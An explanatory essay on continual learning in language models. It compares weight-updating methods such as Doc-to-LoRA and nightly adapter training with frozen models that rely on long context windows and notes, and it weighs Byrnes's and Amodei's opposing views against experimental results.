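Other researchers have pursued the same goal without taking a plan from the brain. A common starting point is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would answer with the document in its context window. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, training looks for new weights θ′ that minimize

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

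Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When the difference is zero, the model behaves as though the document were still in view. However, this training takes minutes for every document.

In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, trained a second network to read a document and produce a change in the language model's weights in a single calculation. The change is a LoRA, a low-rank adapter that adds to the frozen weights and that users can remove at any time. For a long text, the network produces a rank-8 adapter for each chunk of up to 8,000 tokens and stacks them, so four chunks give an adapter of rank 32.

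Dherin and colleagues showed that the effect of a context is equivalent to a weight change that differs for every token. Doc-to-LoRA learns to produce a single change, stored as an adapter, that works well enough for all tokens. On short reading passages, a two-billion-weight model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context window. On questions that required combining facts from several long documents, it reached 86%, and making the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Ordinary context distillation reached 75% and took almost eight minutes. In a simpler test, the model almost always recalled a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length of its context window.

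*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Starting with an empty context window, the adapted model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unfamiliar documents, about 22 percentage points more than the original model. The model sees the correct text before each token it predicts, so the score measures how well it can recite a document. The developers have not yet trained the system on practical tasks.

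Neither system relies on neuroscience. In machine learning, they most closely resemble a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the fast weights of another. The nearest biological parallel is to the genomic network of Shuvaev and colleagues, which is also a smaller network that generates weights for a larger one, though Charakorn and colleagues do not draw this parallel. Because each document gets its own adapter, documents cannot overwrite one another. But the model also does not combine them into general knowledge, and someone would have to decide which adapters to load for each question.

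### Learning 100 passages in a row

Writing one passage after another into the same weights is much harder. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight model to choose which of its 28 layers to update for each new passage. The model writes a list of up to ten layer numbers, and fine-tuning then changes only those layers. Training rewarded the model for answering questions about the new passage and penalized it for forgetting earlier ones.

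| Method | Correct right after each passage | Correct on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, applied to one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Self-consolidation, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Self-consolidation | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The method kept far more than SEAL did, but after 100 passages the model answered fewer questions about them than it had before reading any, because the updates had damaged its existing knowledge more than they had added to it. Choosing which layers to update made little difference to retention, since always updating the last ten did nearly as well, but it mattered more for learning each new passage.

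The method did better when the model had to absorb a single long document in pieces. With documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it answered 42.3% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% for the original model when given the whole document. With longer documents, training on the whole text at once scored higher, at 41.5% compared with 37.0% for the method. Wang, Gupta and colleagues cite theories of memory consolidation as motivation, but the method imitates the brain only in the general idea of moving experience into lasting storage.

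### Nightly training against repeated summaries

People who use a model for long projects already depend on summaries when a conversation outgrows the context window, and the software may later summarize those summaries. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested whether overnight training would preserve more than summaries do. They generated ten long conversations about software projects, each followed by three more on the same project, and asked 1,146 questions about the original ten.

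The training method used an outside language model to extract facts from the conversations and write about 20 short practice dialogues for each fact. It then trained an adapter for a seven-billion-weight model on these dialogues, and the model answered with nothing in its context window. In the comparison, the same model answered from a summary that had been compressed to about a sixth of its length three times, with a new conversation added each time.

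| Type of question | After three rounds of summarizing | After training | Full conversation in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Lessons from earlier mistakes | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Project details | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All questions | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

The gap is large, but the comparison leaves out two cases. Each night's training started with a fresh adapter and used facts from every conversation so far. This is the mixed practice of the penguin experiment, which avoids catastrophic forgetting, so the study doesn't show that a model can learn day after day without its old records. The study also didn't test a system that keeps the full conversations and searches them when needed, which would lose much less information than repeated summarizing.

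Dennis and colleagues use the biology more to organize their study than to design their method. They compare extracting facts to storage in the hippocampus, and training to consolidation in the neocortex. They also borrow the names of human memory types, calling the lessons from mistakes "procedural" memory. Procedural memory survives best in people with amnesia, such as H.M., but in the summaries it survived much worse than the preferences did. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and attribute it to procedural memory using separate brain systems. The "procedural" label may also be wrong, because a rule about which function to call is a fact that someone can state, unlike a manual skill.

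In one of their own examples, the software extracted the false lesson that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(), and wrote practice dialogues that avoid it. Training on the lesson would store this error in the model's weights, where a user could not see or delete it.

### Forgotten tasks may still be in the network

All of these methods assume that learning something new destroys what was there before. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much a network really loses. They trained models on a series of sentence-classification tasks. Then they froze everything except the output head and retrained it. The output head is the last layer, which turns internal activations into scores for each possible answer.

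Average accuracy across all tasks fell to 11% after plain fine-tuning on one task after another. Retraining the output head brought it back to 75%, compared with 96% for a model that had learned all the tasks together. With three methods that used replay or copied the outputs of an earlier version of the model, retraining the head recovered 96% to 99% of the lost accuracy. So most of the knowledge was still in the network, but the head had become biased toward recent tasks and no longer used that knowledge correctly.

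This makes networks more like the mice in Tomás Ryan's experiments, whose forgotten memories were still in their brains but could not be recalled. The comparison is limited, partly because Kim and colleagues retrained the head on examples of the old tasks just before each test, which a model in use could not do. A more practical version, which kept roughly one example per category, improved accuracy by about 24 points. Plain fine-tuning also did real damage on some material. Retraining the head left a gap of about 44 points on one set of tasks about relations between people and things.

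The finding matters for the sleep framework, which uses new weights to prevent forgetting, because some of that forgetting might be fixable with less compute. Researchers could check by retraining the output head of a model that had learned many passages in sequence. If the model could then answer questions about the early passages again, the later updates would have hidden those facts, not erased them. Facts may behave differently from categories, though, because a model has to produce facts word by word.

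### What today's products do

As far as the companies' public statements show, none of these methods has reached the assistants most people use. In *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post from October 27, 2026, Behrouz and Mirrokni write that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. Dennis and colleagues report that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave each user's weights frozen and rely on memory in the context window. Claude's saved notes are one example. Cursor releases frequent updates, but it gives every user the same version.

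Cost is one reason. Dennis and colleagues estimated that their overnight training would cost about $5 per user per night on rented hardware, or $150 a month, several times the price of a typical chatbot subscription. The same training took about eight hours on a high-end consumer graphics card, so some people could run it at home. Safety is another reason, because the researchers did not measure whether nightly training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trained a separate adapter for every customer would have to test each one, or trust that none had changed in a dangerous way.

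Saved notes avoid both problems, and people can read and correct them. But they are limited to what fits in the context window, and the model has to reread them every session.

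## Can a model with frozen weights match what years of experience do for a person?

Notes and a long context window let a frozen model use information from last week. A person who has spent 20 years in a profession has gained more than a record of those years, and researchers disagree about whether a model could gain the equivalent without changing its weights. Steven Byrnes, whose theory treats the cortex as a learner that starts from scratch, argues it could not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it might.

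### Byrnes's argument

In a 2026 essay, Byrnes starts with what he considers clear cases of learning, including AlphaZero. AlphaZero uses one rule to choose its next move and another to permanently change its weights so that later moves will be better. It can go from random weights to expert play because new learning builds on earlier learning. Byrnes thinks brains learn in the same broad way. People invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to copy them from. He calls this kind of learning acquiring knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about the world, and distinguishes it from keeping track of information.

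With frozen weights, a language model can hold anything it gains after release only in its activations or in text it can reread. Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why he thinks this is too little. A transformer learns to predict each move that DeepMind's Atari-playing network makes as it learns Breakout, from its first random moves through a million steps of improvement. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

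The frozen transformer might copy the play it has seen quite well. Byrnes doubts that it could keep improving as the original Atari network did, because that network improved by repeatedly changing its own weights under its own learning rule. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do so by considering every possible program, including the Atari network. A real transformer is limited to whichever fixed weights come closest. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learner becomes after millions of steps is to run those steps, and that longer reasoning by the frozen model does not help.

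He applies the same reasoning to people. A model may be able to imitate someone today, or the same person after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that many texts explain. But it can't imitate growth well enough to match that person after years of work in a field that no text describes. His test case is a giant textbook for a science very different from anything in the training data. If developers put the textbook in the context window and left the weights unchanged, he expects the model could not understand the field, criticize it or build on it.

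The weakest step in the argument is from "a different learning algorithm" to "beyond the reach of activations". Capone and Falorsi built a network with fixed synapses that performs gradient descent on weights stored as firing rates, so activations can carry out some real learning. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning programs improving at simple tasks. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved by trial and error on new tasks of the same kind. Byrnes is unconvinced by this research, but he accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates, so the dispute is about how much learning activations can do.

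Weights hold far more information than even a million-token window, which seems to favor learning by changing the weights. But a small input can be enough to produce great skill, as AlphaZero's skill follows from a few rules and an enormous amount of calculation. The harder problem for a frozen model is where to keep the results of the calculation. It can write them down as text, but it has to interpret that text again each time with the same weights.

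The mice studied by Hattori and colleagues fit Byrnes's picture, since beginners needed a form of plasticity that experts could do without.

### How long a window would a career need?

In a February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei when an AI system could replace a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's taste and audience. Amodei replied that the very broad skills models acquire before release, combined with in-context learning, might be enough. He described in-context learning as something like human on-the-job learning, though "a little weaker and a little short term", and said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. One way to extend this is to make the context longer, which he considers an engineering problem rather than a research problem. His view conflicts with Byrnes's claim that activations cannot substitute for long-term weight changes.

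Suppose a day of work experience is equivalent to eight hours of reading at 250 words a minute, or about 160,000 tokens. The table shows how much context different periods of work would fill, and how much memory the saved activations would need at Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token.

| Experience | Tokens | Saved activations |
|---|---|---|
| About six working days | 1 million | 320 gigabytes |
| Six months of work | 20 million | 6.4 terabytes |
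| Twenty years of work | 800 million | 256 terabytes |

For a single worker, the last figure would fill the memory of around a thousand of today's large AI chips. Newer designs store much less per token. Judged by memory alone, six months of experience looks achievable, but a whole career looks very expensive.

The model also has to use all that text well. Patel said that people notice models getting worse as contexts grow. Amodei answered that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. He said they can fix this, but doing so takes resources. Even perfect use of a long context window would not solve the problem in Byrnes's textbook example, because a larger window holds more of the textbook without making its concepts more familiar.

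Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the top complaints he saw about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that code is unusual because it is a written memory of the project, which few other jobs have. Video editors don't write down most of what they learn about a client's taste. Amodei answered that a model could study past edits and ask the staff questions, and he guessed that AI would match the experienced editor within one to three years.

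The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that everything could in theory go into the context window, but says the important difference is how much a learner gets from each example. If that is right, a model might need far more than six months of examples to learn what an editor learns in six months, and the table would understate the problem.

### Notes, databases and a return to the weights

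In another reply, a reader questioned Byrnes's definition of learning with the example of an agent that stores a user's favorite color in a database and looks it up when needed. The agent's weights never change, yet it acquires facts and uses them later, and it could in principle store the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered that this was not what he meant by "real" continual learning, and that he did not mind what others called it.

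Whether the agent's ability keeps growing matters more than what we call the process. Byrnes compares a 15-year-old who receives an excellent set of notes with one who spends 20 years becoming an expert, and thinks no notes could replace the years. People can't absorb a medical textbook just by owning it. But pretraining has already given a language model an expert's vocabulary in most existing fields, so a short note can be enough to change what it does. The comparison is fairer for fields that do not exist yet, because pretraining can't have taught the model their vocabulary.

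*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that saved notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models improve at using them. It treats these notes as equivalent to the summaries that software writes when a context window fills up. One difficulty is getting models to ignore irrelevant notes. In the paper's example, a saved note mentioned apples, and Claude ignored it in conversations where it was irrelevant, but Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

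A third group of critics accepts that lasting learning requires weight changes but doesn't see this as much of an obstacle. A model could train on its own notes about what it learned in context, as the sleep methods do, and Doc-to-LoRA suggests that turning text into weight changes could come to take little compute. Byrnes replies that such a system would be learning through the code that updates its weights, so it wouldn't be a counterexample to his claim about frozen models. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights.

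This reply doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, but it makes the argument less important for forecasting. The reply depends on methods that don't yet work well when a model has to learn many things in a row. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but as of December 2026 the assistants most people use still have frozen weights.

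### The same facts in context and in weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context window, then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

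The main dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping the real relationships between them but using invented words. For example, "gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammal". The researchers spread these facts over 2,200 short articles. A model that had read them should be able to reverse a fact (abmes include gruds) or combine two (if abmes are rony, then gruds are rony). Three smaller tests used 100 comparisons between invented things, 69 pairs of logical statements, and descriptions of fictional celebrities.

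| Test | After fine-tuning | With the documents in context |
|---|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from a description, after seeing only the name first | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Reverse a comparison between invented things | Lower | Somewhat better |
| Draw a conclusion from two statements | Above chance | Much better |
| Reverse or combine facts about the 110 categories | Above chance | Better |
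| Infer facts about a category from its parent category alone | Poor | Barely better |

On the celebrity test, guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names it had been trained to produce.

These results show that text in the context window can be more useful than the same text in the weights, which supports Amodei's view. But the documents contained every fact the model needed for its deductions, while learning a profession also involves finding out things that nobody has stated.

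Several details support Byrnes instead. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, in-context performance dropped substantially. They suspect that models use a long context less well when they haven't already learned what its words mean, which is a mild version of Byrnes's prediction about the textbook. On the largest datasets, they showed the model only an eighth of the documents because longer contexts caused interference. On some questions, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning.

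The most relevant result comes from a preliminary experiment on a made-up mathematical procedure. The model had to turn 35^x × sin(x) into sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x), following rules that it could learn only from examples. In-context learning did better with few examples, but its performance stayed about the same as the number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. Byrnes would expect this pattern, with activations allowing fast early learning and weight changes allowing longer improvement, but the result comes from only one artificial task.

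Lampinen and colleagues also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They had a model read the documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and consequences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often beat in-context learning, though the added text contained no new facts, only the model's own conclusions from the documents. This is good evidence for the critics who want to move context into weights, at least when the conclusions are a step or two away from the text.

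Neither fine-tuning nor in-context learning is better on every task. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. When they used the same model and number of examples for both methods, fine-tuned models could also do well on material unlike their training examples.

### Learning a language from a book

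Rare languages offer a more natural test, because they may be almost absent from the training text. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its spelling overlapped with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had learned from the same materials. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the whole book in its context window, translated about as well as that person.

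A model with frozen weights appeared to learn Kalamang in one sitting from a grammar book. In 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences from its explanations and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The model seemed to translate by matching words and phrases, with little sign that it used the grammar rules, and a person who did the same would not have learned much Kalamang.

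More recent tests have had mixed results. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning for recognizing new strings of the kind the models had practiced, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which symbols the language used, even when the rules were identical. A learner that had grasped the rules should do equally well with any symbols, so this resembles the result when Lampinen and colleagues changed the celebrities' names. Models also don't seem to accumulate separate lessons well in context, since the model that learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other lost most of its gains.

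None of these experiments directly tests Byrnes's textbook claim. To learn Kalamang, a model needs new labels for ideas it already has, such as houses, fish and relatives, and formal languages have no content to understand.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical research is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because the answers are not in any book. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had disproved a long-standing belief about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. These results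 show that language models can do more than repeat what people already know.

Proofs produced by AI models are limited evidence about frozen weights, because a finished proof does not show whether the weights changed while the models worked. In the case with the fullest public account, the weights did change. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents working in parallel showed that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. The model was still in training when the work began on September 1, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version when one became available. OpenAI does not say that this training used the agents' own work on the problem, so the switch may have made them more capable in general without teaching them anything about fluids.

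Other features of the effort support the view that text can carry learning forward. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on the main problem, and later gathered the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. The proof came about 88 hours after the start. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the main problem, an average of 13 million each. That is far more than a million-token window holds, so results had to pass between agents as messages and summaries.

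Possible contamination is another complication. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly in OpenAI's own software. OpenAI says the agents never saw that work and the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its software helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. If that happened, some of the relevant knowledge would have been in the weights.

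Byrnes argues that an automatic proof checker gives AI systems an outside check on their work, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. That objection is weaker for Navier–Stokes, where the agents found their proof before it was formally checked. It is also unclear whether the proofs contain new concepts that others can use. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain important ideas, but nobody can yet teach them. A few days of work, however many agents take part, is also much shorter than the century that Byrnes imagines a sealed group of AI systems working without human help.

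### What a decisive test would look like

The test would need a field that is missing from the weights. Developers could train a model only on text written before 1900 and then give it textbooks on quantum mechanics. But the supply of old text is small, so the model might fail because it was weak rather than because its weights were frozen. Or specialists could spend a year building a new area of mathematics in secret, with its own objects and methods, and write the textbook for it.

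Researchers would then compare copies of one model. The first would keep its weights frozen but could use a long context window and unlimited notes. The second would also train on the textbook and on its own conclusions, as in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. Both would have the same computing budget, and the researchers would check that the frozen copy's weights stayed identical. They would also have to stop the frozen copy from training another network, since it could then learn through that network's weight changes. A group of graduate students would study the same textbook for comparison.

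The questions should require more than looking things up. The model might have to find deliberate errors in the textbook, choose between two definitions, and prove results that depend on its own earlier results. Above all, the test should last for months and measure progress repeatedly, because Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can keep up for a short time.

If the frozen copy kept improving alongside the trained copy and the students, his central claim would be wrong. If it leveled off while the trained copy kept improving, he would be right about frozen models, and those who want to move context into weights would be right that the limit can be removed. If both copies leveled off while the students kept improving, the limit would come from how language models learn, rather than from freezing their weights.
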